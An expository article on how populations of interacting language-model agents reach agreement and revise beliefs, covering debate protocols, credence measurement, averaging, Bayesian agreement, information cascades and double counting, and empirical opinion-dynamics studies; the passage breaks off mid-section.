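# Agreement and reassessment of beliefs in populations of interacting AI agents

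## What it means for AI agents to agree and to reassess

Developers of AI systems increasingly ask several copies of a language model the same question, show each copy the others' answers, and ask again. Suppose five copies answer a yes/no question, and three say yes and two say no. Each copy then reads the other four answers and answers again, and this time four say yes. After one more round, all five say yes.

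A user who sees only the final tally cannot tell why the agents agree. The two dissenters may have found a real mistake in their own reasoning, or they may simply have gone along with the larger group. Or the model that all five run on may lean towards yes, so that they would have given that answer without any discussion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) points out that three agreeing agents may supply three pieces of evidence, or one decision that spread by copying.

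### The debate protocol

In this setting, an *agent* is a program, usually a language model with a prompt and a memory, that gives answers and can read other agents' answers. The term is often used more broadly, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that break goals into plans, call external tools, retrieve documents and act over many steps. Experiments on agreement mostly use the simpler agents described first. A *population* is a set of agents that read one another's outputs over several rounds, and it may have three members or ten thousand.

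The exchange among the five copies is a multi-agent debate, a format that goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) define it formally in *Debate or Vote*. Each agent receives the question and gives a first answer without seeing the others' answers. In every later round, each agent receives the question again, along with the previous round's answers from its neighbours (a set that includes the agent itself), and all agents update their answers simultaneously. After the last round, a voting rule returns the most frequent answer. The designer chooses each agent's neighbours. All agents may read one another's answers, each may read only a few others', or one central agent may merge all the replies.

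Majority voting is the same procedure with zero rounds of debate, so it counts only the agents' first answers. It is a useful baseline because voting improves accuracy even when the agents don't communicate. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, Choi and colleagues measured an average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 72 percent for a single agent and 77 percent for a vote among five. If a debate beats a single agent by the same five points, that is no evidence that conversation helps.

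Debate also gives each agent extra turns, which could change its answers even if it never saw another agent's reply. Batra and colleagues account for this with a *reflection control*, in which the same agents answer the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's replies. They ran both conditions with three copies of the same model, separately for each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B-it.

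### Outputs and beliefs

Copies of one model share all their parameters and, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes, differ only through sampling. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent's *output*, the text or answer it produces, is therefore only a proxy for its *belief*, the degree of confidence behind that output.

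Choi and colleagues build this into their mathematical model. Each agent has a positive weight for each possible answer. To respond, it draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one) with those weights as parameters, then draws one answer according to those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

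Suppose those weights put 60 percent on yes for all five copies. A copy asked twice, with nothing to read in between, then contradicts itself 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The five copies' first answers have a yes majority about 68 percent of the time and are unanimous about 9 percent of the time. A three-to-two split need not reflect any difference of opinion, because five draws from this same belief split that way more often than not.

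Philosophers still disagree about whether a language model holds beliefs in any richer sense. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set most of that dispute aside and ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. They assume that the model's belief about each case is a single hidden number between 0 and 1, and they give the model 16 different requests about that case, which include stating a probability, rating the likelihood on a scale, making a decision, and accepting or refusing a bet. The cases come from kidney-disease screening, transcripts of the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. If the replies are consistent, the hidden number inferred from some of them should predict the rest. For highly capable models it does, and the predictions rank cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent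 of the time. The predictions are much worse for less capable models. This calls for some caution about debate experiments, many of which use models of ten billion parameters or fewer, where the idea of one stable belief behind many outputs probably has the least support.

Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then split it into several continuations and questioned each separately. The model's beliefs changed appreciably as it reasoned. It therefore makes sense to assign a belief to the running instance, meaning the model plus everything in its context, rather than always to the model itself. Five copies that start with the same belief can hold five different ones after reading different replies.

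### Measuring a credence

An agent's *credence* in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. Experimenters try to infer it from the agent's final answer, a probability the agent states, or the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

Users act on an agent's final answer, and final answers are easy to count, but they reveal little about how confident the agent is. An agent that is 51 percent confident the answer is yes and one that is 99 percent confident will both usually answer yes, so a population's confidence can rise or fall a lot while almost no answers change. Final answers can also be missing. Batra and colleagues found that, with a limit of 512 tokens per reply, Qwen3.5-9B ran out of tokens before giving its final answer in 28 to 50 percent of responses.

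Asking a small model to state its confidence as a number is often not a reliable way to measure that confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The form of the question also matters. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that, in uncertain scenarios, a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it used words and in 80 percent when it used a number. Larger models tend to round. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that over 92 percent of the probability on the leading candidates fell on multiples of five. An agent that states 95 before a debate therefore has almost no room to report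 higher confidence after its peers agree, and rounding may hide a shift from 82 to 84.

None of this proves that agents misreport their beliefs. An agent can be badly overconfident and still sincere, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They test whether the stated number accounts for what the agent does. On diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, they asked models for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. If the probability captured all the information the agent had, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision would not help predict who was actually ill. It did help, so in that sense the models had more information than they reported, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder likewise rate stated probabilities as fairly good measurements, especially in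 highly capable models. Results on long tasks are less encouraging. Across four models, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Experimenters can use token probabilities to measure which answer an agent favours without asking it. They append the opening of an answer line to the text and read how much probability the model puts on each option at that point. Batra and colleagues use the difference log p(Y) − log p(X), where X is the agent's previous answer and Y is the answer of a peer who disagrees. This margin can move towards Y well before the written answer changes. However, the model might not have answered at that point on its own. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported that, for instruction-tuned models, first-token probabilities badly misrepresent the answer in the text and depend more on the format of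 the prompt than that answer does. The timing of the reading matters even more when the model reasons before answering. In the experiments of Batra and colleagues, among agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone, a reading taken before they wrote any reasoning matched the eventual answer in only 13 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely on the same item. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found in an audit that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activity inside a model, right after its answer, explained 38 percent of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained, so stated confidence is not just a noisy copy of those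 probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure looks better calibrated can change with the method of comparison, even for identical answers.

Some researchers combine a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the digits that a model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measures credence in much the same way. Because there is no gold standard for these measures, a change of belief that appears on two of them deserves more trust than one that appears on only one. It is also safer to compare an agent's reading with its own earlier reading than to rely on any single reading.

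### Agreement with whom, and about what

*Population agreement* is the degree to which all agents hold the same answer, regardless of who interacts with whom. *Encounter agreement* is the share of interactions in which the two partners already hold the same answer. If a large population pairs up at random and a fraction p answers yes, two partners match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.68 when 80 percent answer yes. The two kinds of agreement therefore rise and fall together under random pairing, but they can differ when pairing isn't random. For example, if five agents answer yes, five answer no, and each reads only agents who share its answer, the population is as divided as it can be. Yet the partners agree in every encounter, so no single conversation can distinguish this split from consensus.

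What the agents agree about matters as much. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 and had each agent pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. The prompt never mentioned a population, and agents were rewarded only for matching their partner. Still, with three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter by round 15. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest of the four, took longer.

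Such a letter is a *convention*. Any of the ten would have worked, so the agents succeed just by agreeing, and none of them can be mistaken about it. Agents that agree on a factual claim have coordinated just as well, but they can all be wrong, as when five copies of a model agree that bats are blind. The same process may well produce both kinds of agreement, so experiments on conventions can show a good deal about how agreement arises, but not whether it is correct. Many questions fit neither category neatly. Whether legislators should face strict term limits, for example, is not an arbitrary choice, but it has no reference answer. The benchmark of 2,400 questions by Batra and colleagues includes 700 without a reference answer, and on those a change of stance measures only influence.

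### Reassessment, revision and the chance of meeting disagreement

*Reassessment* is an agent's re-examination of a belief it holds, whether or not the belief then changes. *Revision* is a change of answer or credence. Experimenters usually observe revision and infer reassessment from it. This inference can be wrong because an agent may change its answer without re-examining the belief, or re-examine the belief and keep its answer.

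In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In 3,427 attempts per model at mathematics problems, they located each candidate answer and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90 percent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one, although the text after the first candidate took up between 17 and 48 percent of all tokens. These counts don't distinguish real checking from restatement. Conversely, an answer can change without any re-examination, because a copy of a model that gives one answer 60 percent of the time may give a different answer when sampled again.

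A piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the causes apart. It comes from no paper; it is introduced here and follows from the definition of conditional probability. If agents reassess only when they meet disagreement, then

reassessment rate = chance of meeting disagreement × chance of reassessing after meeting it.

The chance that an agent meets disagreement is one minus encounter agreement, so it depends on the spread of answers and on who meets whom. The chance that it then reassesses depends on its model, prompt and memory. Suppose agents reassess in half of their disagreements. In a large population where 80 percent answer yes and pairing is random, 32 percent of encounters bring disagreement, so the reassessment rate is 16 percent. If the same agents choose partners so that only 4 percent of encounters bring disagreement, the rate drops to 2 percent. An observer who saw only the falling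 rate could think the agents had become more stubborn, although they are still as likely to reassess when they meet disagreement.

In a group, how often agents encounter disagreement depends on how an encounter is defined. When four of five agents answer yes and one answers no, only four of the ten possible pairs disagree, but in a fully connected debate every agent reads at least one reply that contradicts its own.

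The agents of Ashery and colleagues come close to satisfying the assumption, at least if revision counts as reassessment. When there were two names to choose from, an agent whose first encounter succeeded kept its name the next time in 99.4 percent of cases, and an agent whose first encounter failed switched in 97.3 percent. If half of first encounters fail, about 49 percent of agents change their name at the second, and nearly all of those changes follow a mismatch. Other systems are designed so that agents answer again only if they disagree. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a variant in which an odd number of agents answer first and then debate only if no answer has more than half the votes. An odd number of agents always produces a majority on a yes/no question, so the five copies would have stopped at three to two and never become unanimous.

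In other settings, agents also reassess when they meet no disagreement. A standard debate asks every agent to answer again in every round, including agents whose peers all agree with them. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied went back over their answers with no peers present. Agents in the reflection control also changed their answers with nobody to contradict them, and on Llama-3.1-8B these revisions lowered accuracy. The full formula therefore has a second term, the chance of meeting agreement times the chance of reassessing anyway. If the agents in the example also reassess in a tenth of the encounters where they meet agreement, choosing like-minded partners cuts their reassessment rate from 23 percent to 12, a much milder fall than the one from 16 percent to 2 without the second term.

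## Why agents that learn from one another come to agree

The reassessment formula takes the spread of answers as given and doesn't explain why it tends to narrow once agents read one another's answers. Statisticians, economists and sociologists studied this question long before language models existed, mostly with people in mind, and found four different explanations. Agents may average their opinions, treat one another's opinions as evidence and reason from it correctly, follow those who answered earlier, or count the same evidence several times without noticing. Each can be illustrated with a few agents and some arithmetic.

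### Averaging

In *Reaching a Consensus*, DeGroot (1974) described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the group's opinions. In symbols,

x(t+1) = Wx(t),

where x(t) lists the agents' opinions after t rounds and row i of the matrix W holds the weights that agent i gives to each agent, itself included. Each row sums to one, and the weights stay the same in every round. DeGroot had whole probability distributions in mind, but the model works just as well for single numbers such as credences.

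Three agents, A, B and C, have credences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in some claim. If each weights all three credences equally, they all hold 0.6 after one round and stay there. Suppose instead that A gives weight 0.8 to its own credence and 0.1 to each of the others, while B and C each give 0.4 to A, 0.5 to themselves and 0.1 to the remaining agent. In the first round, B moves to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.69. By the same calculation, A moves to 0.81 and C to 0.57.

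| Round | A | B | C | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.690 | 0.570 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.740 | 0.721 | 0.038 |

The three converge on 0.75. Agreement is hard to avoid under this rule, because the agent with the highest opinion lowers it if it listens to any agent with a lower one, and the agent with the lowest opinion raises it if it listens to any agent with a higher one. Convergence is guaranteed if every agent can influence every other, at least through intermediaries, and the pattern of listening does not make opinions repeat in a cycle. For example, two agents that each adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever. Such cycles cannot occur in a connected group if at least one agent gives some weight to its own last opinion.

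The consensus depends on the agents' starting opinions and on each agent's *influence*, the weight of its starting opinion in the consensus. An agent's influence is the sum of its listeners' influences (its own included), each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives the agent. In matrix terms, s = sW, where s is the list of influences. Here A has an influence of 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each, so the consensus is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.75. If A and C trade places in the matrix, the same three opinions lead to a consensus of 0.45, which changes the group's answer from "probably" to "probably not".

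The speed of agreement depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of W, which is 0.4 in this example, so the gap shrinks to 40 percent of its size in each round. If every agent moved only a sixth as far per round, the eigenvalue would be 0.9. The group would still end at 0.75, but the gap would take 39 rounds instead of 5 to fall below 0.01.

The agents' agreement on 0.75 doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) examines when averaging leads a large group to the truth. It assumes that each agent's first opinion equals the truth plus an error, and that these errors are independent and zero on average. The group's consensus then approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks towards zero. This is because the consensus is a weighted average of first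 opinions, so the errors cancel out only if no agent's opinion keeps a fixed share of the weight. In the example above, A has so much influence that the consensus of three agents is as variable as the average of two independent opinions.

Too much influence can be hard to spot. Suppose each member of a large group gives 99 percent of its weight to itself and 1 percent to a leader, and the leader gives 99 percent to itself and spreads 1 percent over everybody else. By the formula of Golub and Jackson, the leader has half of all the influence, whether the group has ten members or ten million, even though each member relies almost entirely on itself. The leader's share depends on how much weight it receives from each member compared with how much it gives to the others in total. Or suppose the agents stand in a line, and each gives 90 percent of its weight to the agent in front and 10 percent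 to the agent behind (the first and last agents give themselves the weight that would otherwise go past the end of the line). In a long line, the first agent has about 89 percent of the influence, although only one other agent listens to it directly.

Golub and Jackson also find that this doesn't happen if no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives out and small groups don't ignore most of the population. Fast agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. If everyone copies one agent, the group agrees at once but adopts that agent's error. A group takes a long time to agree when each agent puts nearly all its weight on its own belief and spreads the rest equally among the others, but it ends up close to the truth.

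Their theorem also assumes that every agent starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) lets most agents start with no opinion. Even when ordinary averaging would have used every agent's information, the final consensus may then reflect only some of it, and in the worst networks only one agent's.

Real groups often fail to agree, and two changes to the model allow for that. In one, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen let agents stay partly attached to their first opinions. In each round, an agent mixes the weighted average of current opinions with the opinion it started from. If A, B and C weight one another equally and give half of the total weight to their first opinions, they move to 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45 in the first round, which halves the gap between A and C, and then stay there.

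In bounded-confidence models, each agent instead averages only the opinions within a set distance of its own, called the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, agents A, B and C, starting at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, all reach 0.6 in two rounds, but with a tolerance of 0.29 none of them moves. If B starts at 0.8 and the tolerance is 0.2, A and B meet at 0.85 while C stays at 0.3, and the two clusters never merge. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), accordingly places bounded confidence among the models of fragmentation rather than consensus. Encounter agreement is still complete within each cluster.

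All of these rules are assumptions about behaviour. Nobody programs a debating agent to take a weighted average, so researchers have to measure whether a language model's revisions follow any of them.

### Bayesian exchange of opinions

Averaging is a fairly crude way to learn. An ideal reasoner would infer what another agent must have seen to hold its opinion, and update on that by the rules of probability. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two such reasoners must hold equal credences if they share a prior and their credences are common knowledge.

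One condition is a *common prior*, meaning that both agents would give every event the same probability before receiving any private evidence. They may have seen completely different evidence since. Aumann follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The assumption is contentious, and Aumann admits that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. This might count against a common prior, but they may also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

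The other condition is that the two current credences, or *posteriors*, are *common knowledge*, which means that both agents know them, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. Two agents that trust each other can make their credences common knowledge by announcing them face to face.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's credence is q. Then A would hold q in every situation consistent with what is common knowledge, so the average over those situations, weighted by the prior, is also q. B has the same prior, so if B's credence is also common knowledge, the same argument shows that it equals the same average. The two credences are therefore equal.

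Two agents can know each other's credences and still disagree, as an example of Aumann's shows. There are four equally likely cases, and the claim is true in cases 1 and 4. A learns whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. B learns only whether it is case 4. The actual case is 1, so A's credence is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. A knows B's credence, because B would hold 1/3 in both case 1 and case 2. B knows A's, because A always holds 1/2. They can still disagree because B doesn't know that A knows B's credence. B can't rule out case 3, and in that case A would not know whether B held 1/3 or 1.

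When A and B talk, B announces 1/3, which rules out case 4 for both of them. If the case had been 3, A would now know it and would drop to 0. A instead announces 1/2 again, so B can rule out case 3 as well and moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents with a common prior and a finite number of possible pieces of information will always reach the same credence if they keep announcing their credences and revising them. For any number n, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. An observer would see no revisions until the last step, although both agents had been ruling out possibilities throughout. The result assumes that the two agents keep talking, but agents that are free to choose other partners may stop.

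Two agents may agree without either learning what the other knows. Suppose A and B each see the toss of a different fair coin, and the claim is that the two coins match. Whatever each agent saw, its credence in the claim is 1/2. They both announce 1/2, so they agree, and repeating the announcements would change nothing. If either had said how its coin landed, the other would have known whether the coins matched and could have announced the answer.

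Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that such cases are rare. With probability 1, a single exchange takes the agents to the credence they would have reached by pooling all their information. For example, if the coins are slightly unfair and each lands heads 51 percent of the time, A's credence that they match is 51 percent after seeing heads and 49 percent after seeing tails, so its announcement reveals what it saw. But this only works if agents state their credences exactly. Language models tend to state confidence in multiples of five percent, and an agent that rounds both numbers to 50 percent no longer reveals what it saw. The rarity result is therefore less reassuring for agents that exchange rounded numbers or bare answers than for ideal Bayesians.

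A credence also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example from Aumann, two people start out believing that a coin is equally likely to have any frequency of heads. Each tosses it in private and then states a probability that the next toss will land heads. Someone who tossed once and saw heads says 2/3, and so does someone who saw three heads and a tail. Suppose one person says 2/3 and the other says 1/3. If each made a single toss, the pooled evidence gives 1/2. If the first made one toss and the second made four, it gives 3/7, or about 0.43. The two can still reach agreement by continuing to exchange credences, but each has to reason about how many tosses the other probably made.

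Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI agents reach decisions, that applying Aumann's theorem to debates between language models is only a modelling assumption. Copies of one model may seem an ideal case for the theorem because they share all their parameters, but Chang and Chang hold that agents built on a common base model only approximate a common prior, and that what the agents do share makes their beliefs strongly correlated. They conclude that convergence alone should count as close to uninformative about whether the claim under debate is true. It becomes informative if new evidence accompanied the change of belief, if an outside judge reaches the same verdict from that evidence, and if the verdict survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different speaking order.

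This is an argument, not an experimental result, and "close to uninformative" is probably too strong as a general rule, since how informative agreement is depends on how correlated the agents' errors are. But the main point seems right. Language models don't reliably update as Bayesians, and their stated credences don't capture everything they know. Even if they met every premise, the theorem would only show that they had to agree. The more exactly two agents share a prior, the less evidence their agreement provides about whether that prior was good.

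### Information cascades

In the Bayesian conversation, agents can exchange credences back and forth, but often an agent sees only what others chose. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that rational agents in this position may soon stop using their own information. Economists call the result an *information cascade*, or herding.

Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, restate the standard model. One of two options is correct, and here both start out equally likely. Agents choose one after another, and each wants to choose correctly. Each receives a private signal that points to the correct option with a known probability, say 70 percent. The signals are independent given which option is correct. Each agent also sees all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. If an agent finds both options equally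 likely, it follows its own signal.

The first agent has only its own signal to go on, so it follows it. The second agent also follows its own signal, either because it matches the first agent's choice or because the two conflict and cancel out, in which case the tie-breaking rule favors the agent's own signal. Everyone can therefore infer the first two signals from the first two choices.

Suppose the first two agents both chose yes. A third agent whose signal is for no has two signals for yes and one for no, so it chooses yes. It would also have chosen yes with a signal for yes, so the fourth agent learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later agent, so they all choose yes, whatever their signals.

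About 15.5 percent of cascades are wrong. The first two signals are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With the remaining probability of 0.42 they conflict, and the process starts again with the next two agents. A cascade therefore begins within any given pair with probability 0.58, and the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.09/0.58. On average, a cascade takes about three and a half agents to start. If agents toss a coin at a tie instead of following their own signals, about 25 percent of cascades are wrong, because a choice then reveals less about the signal behind it.

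A cascade that has reached ten thousand agents is right about 84.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than a majority vote among five agents with independent signals (83.7 percent). If 101 such agents voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. The agents in the cascade have independent signals too, but almost none of that information affects their choices.

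Yet no agent in this example makes a mistake. The third agent is more likely to be right if it ignores its own signal, and so is every agent after it. But when agents do this, later agents can't infer their signals from their choices. Reporting credences would avoid this. After two choices of yes, a third agent with a signal for no would report 70 percent for yes, and one with a signal for yes would report about 93 percent, so the fourth agent could infer the third agent's signal. An agent with much better information can also end a cascade. The earlier choices provide only two signals' worth of evidence, or a credence of 84.5 percent, so an agent whose own signal is more accurate than that will follow that signal, however many agents before it made the same choice.

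Outsiders can use the same logic to steer a herd. Arghal and colleagues study what happens when a planner, such as a recommendation system, controls how accurate the private signals are but can't lie or select the facts. Suppose one agent has chosen yes, so that the public credence in yes is 70 percent, and the planner gives the next agent a signal that is only 65 percent accurate. That agent will choose yes regardless of its signal, so a cascade begins after a single informative choice. Arghal and colleagues prove that, at some levels of public belief, a planner who wants a particular outcome does best by deliberately making signals less accurate. They also simulated the process with language models as planner and agents.

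The cascade model fits AI systems where agents answer in turn and each reads the answers so far, or where one agent's verdict passes down a pipeline. In such a system, the order in which agents answer can decide the outcome. The model fits a standard debate less well, because agents cannot herd in the first round, when none has seen another's answer.

### Double counting

Agents can also agree, and become far too confident, because one agent's evidence reaches another by two routes and that agent counts it twice. Suppose a claim is as likely true as false at the start, and only A finds evidence, which is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A's odds are then 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. B and C have no evidence of their own, but both read A's answer and correctly move to 0.8. D reads only B and C. If it treats them as independent sources, it multiplies their odds and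 gets 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94, although the correct credence is still 0.8. If A then treats D's answer as fresh evidence, it moves to 64 to 1, or 0.98, even though the only evidence is still what A found at the start.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition *persuasion bias*. They show that this bias makes an agent's influence depend on how well connected it is as well as how accurate it is. Averaging has the same defect. Golub and Jackson explain that a weighted average can be exactly the right response to the first round of opinions if the weights match how precise each opinion is, but that it is a mistake to keep the same weights in later rounds, because the neighbours' opinions already reflect one another.

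Suppose that A, B and C are equally well informed and stand in a line, so that A and C each listen to themselves and B, while B listens to all three. Each gives equal weight to everyone it listens to. When attention is mutual and weighted this way, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, including itself. So A, B and C have influences of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The best estimate would give each a third, since they are equally well informed, but B gets 43 percent because it stands in the middle.

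In a fully connected debate the repetition grows quickly. If five agents each read all five answers in every round, A's first answer reaches each agent by one route in the first round of discussion, by 5 routes in the second and by 25 in the third. Suppose again that A has evidence worth odds of 4 to 1 and the other four have none. If every agent multiplies the odds it reads, all five hold a credence of 0.8 after one round, which is correct. After the second round they hold odds of 1,024 to 1, a credence of 0.999, although no new evidence has come in. If they had averaged their credences instead, they would have settled at (0.8 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.56, and most of the information in A's evidence would have been lost. Both methods bring the agents into full agreement, but multiplying makes them much too confident and averaging leaves them not confident enough.

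To correct for repetition, an agent needs to know where each opinion came from. An answer or a number alone doesn't show this. Written reasons may help, since an agent that reads the same argument in four replies can recognise it as one argument. But a copy of a language model can rephrase a peer's argument, which makes the replies look more independent than they are.

### From agreement to truth

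None of these agents' update rules takes the correct answer as an input. An agent in a cascade responds to earlier choices and its own signal, and an agent that averages responds to its neighbours' credences. Given the same inputs, each process runs the same way whether the claim is true or false. Inferring from agreement that the claim is true therefore requires a further premise about where the inputs come from.

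A consensus reached by averaging can be expected to be accurate if the agents' first opinions are right on average, their errors are independent, and no one agent dominates the result. If every agent starts 0.1 too high, the consensus will also be 0.1 too high, whatever the weights or the size of the group. Bayesian agents need a reasonable shared prior and evidence strong enough to correct it. Suppose two agents give a true claim a prior probability of 1 percent, then pool two independent pieces of evidence that each favour it by 4 to 1. They will agree that the claim is probably false, with a credence of 14 percent. Agents that might count the same evidence twice also need to know which opinions share a source.

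The 15.5 percent chance of a wrong cascade applies when the agents' private signals are independent given the truth. If all the agents received the same signal, they would still agree but would be wrong 30 percent of the time, as often as a single agent acting alone.

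## How language-model agents change their beliefs in practice

DeGroot's averaging model predicts that disagreement in a connected group shrinks at a steady rate that depends on who listens to whom, and that the group settles on a weighted average of its members' initial opinions. For language-model agents, the first prediction has held up much better than the second.

### The speed of agreement and its destination

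In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) placed 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network and had them discuss a topic for 80 rounds. The eight topics included bitcoin, veganism, euthanasia and remote work. Each agent's prompt set its initial stance (for, neutral or against) and how much weight it should give to its own previous message and to its neighbours' messages. GPT-5-nano scored how far each message favoured the topic, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

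In 50 discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve. Under averaging, disagreement should halve every ln 2 / (−ln |λ|) rounds, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. This is about three rounds for λ = 0.8 and between six and seven for λ = 0.9. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured were close to these predictions.

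The match probably comes partly from the instructions, which gave the agents the weights that determine λ. In 108 further discussions, the prompts still described agents as self-confident or open-minded but no longer gave numbers for how much they should rely on themselves. The average final disagreement was 0.165, about twice the 0.083 found with the numbers.

The forecast of the final opinion missed by about 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The agents' final opinions depended mostly on the topic. Groups could start out largely in favour of bitcoin and finish against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to shift in favour of it.

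A small pull towards one opinion can explain why the speed fits and the destination does not. Suppose each agent averages as before, but also moves 5 percent of the way towards an opinion b that its model favours on the topic:

x(t+1) = 0.95 Wx(t) + 0.05 b.

If λ is 0.8, disagreement now halves every 2.5 rounds instead of every 3.1, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. The group's consensus moves only 5 percent of the remaining distance to b each round, but after 80 rounds less than 2 percent of the original distance is left. The agents first agree on something near DeGroot's average, then move together to b.

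Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested whether agents' opinions are pulled towards one specific to the language model and the topic. They simulated discussions among agents from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and fitted several models of opinion change to the results. These combined averaging with attachment to first opinions, extra weight for like-minded neighbours, and the pull. Including the pull cut the cumulative error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent, and the trends were similar across language-model families, topics and networks.

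### How strongly agents hold to their first opinion

Agents pulled toward the same opinion can still disagree if they stay attached to their different first opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model calculates an agent's next opinion by giving weight S to the weighted average of current opinions and weight 1 − S to the agent's own first opinion. S is the agent's *susceptibility* to influence. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, estimated S for five language models. For each one, five copies with different first stances spent 20 rounds discussing "What kind of person is Noah?", a fictional topic on which the model should have had no prior view. A sentiment classifier scored their messages numerically.

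Average susceptibility (S) ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so first opinions kept a weight (1 − S) of only 2 to 18 percent. If every agent weights all current opinions equally, 1 − S is also the share of the original gap between two agents that never closes. Two agents that start 0.6 apart would end up about 0.11 apart with GPT-4o mini's value and about 0.01 apart with Mistral Large's. In the same fits, He and colleagues also estimated self-trust, the weight an agent gives its own latest opinion when averaging current opinions. It averaged between 0.13 and 0.31, not far from the 0.2 that equal weighting among five agents would give.

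These figures may overstate how open the agents would otherwise be to influence, because the prompt told them in every round to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions. The individual weights are also uncertain. A discussion of this length provides 95 updates to estimate 20 free weights and five susceptibilities, and updates made after the agents nearly agree provide little information about who influenced whom. In a group of five different models, the estimated weight that DeepSeek V3 gave to Qwen2.5 was 0.76 in the DeGroot experiment and zero in the Friedkin–Johnsen one, where the prompt also included the agent's first opinion. Mistral Large had the highest susceptibility but also the worst fit, so its agents may follow some other rule.

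### Measuring one exchange at a time

Dhayalkar measures the update rule directly in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, rather than inferring it from a whole discussion. In each trial, the model receives a claim, such as "Bats are blind", and a chat history in which it appears to have already given its confidence, say 50 percent. It then receives a message with another participant's estimate, say 80 percent, and is asked for an updated confidence as a two-digit number.

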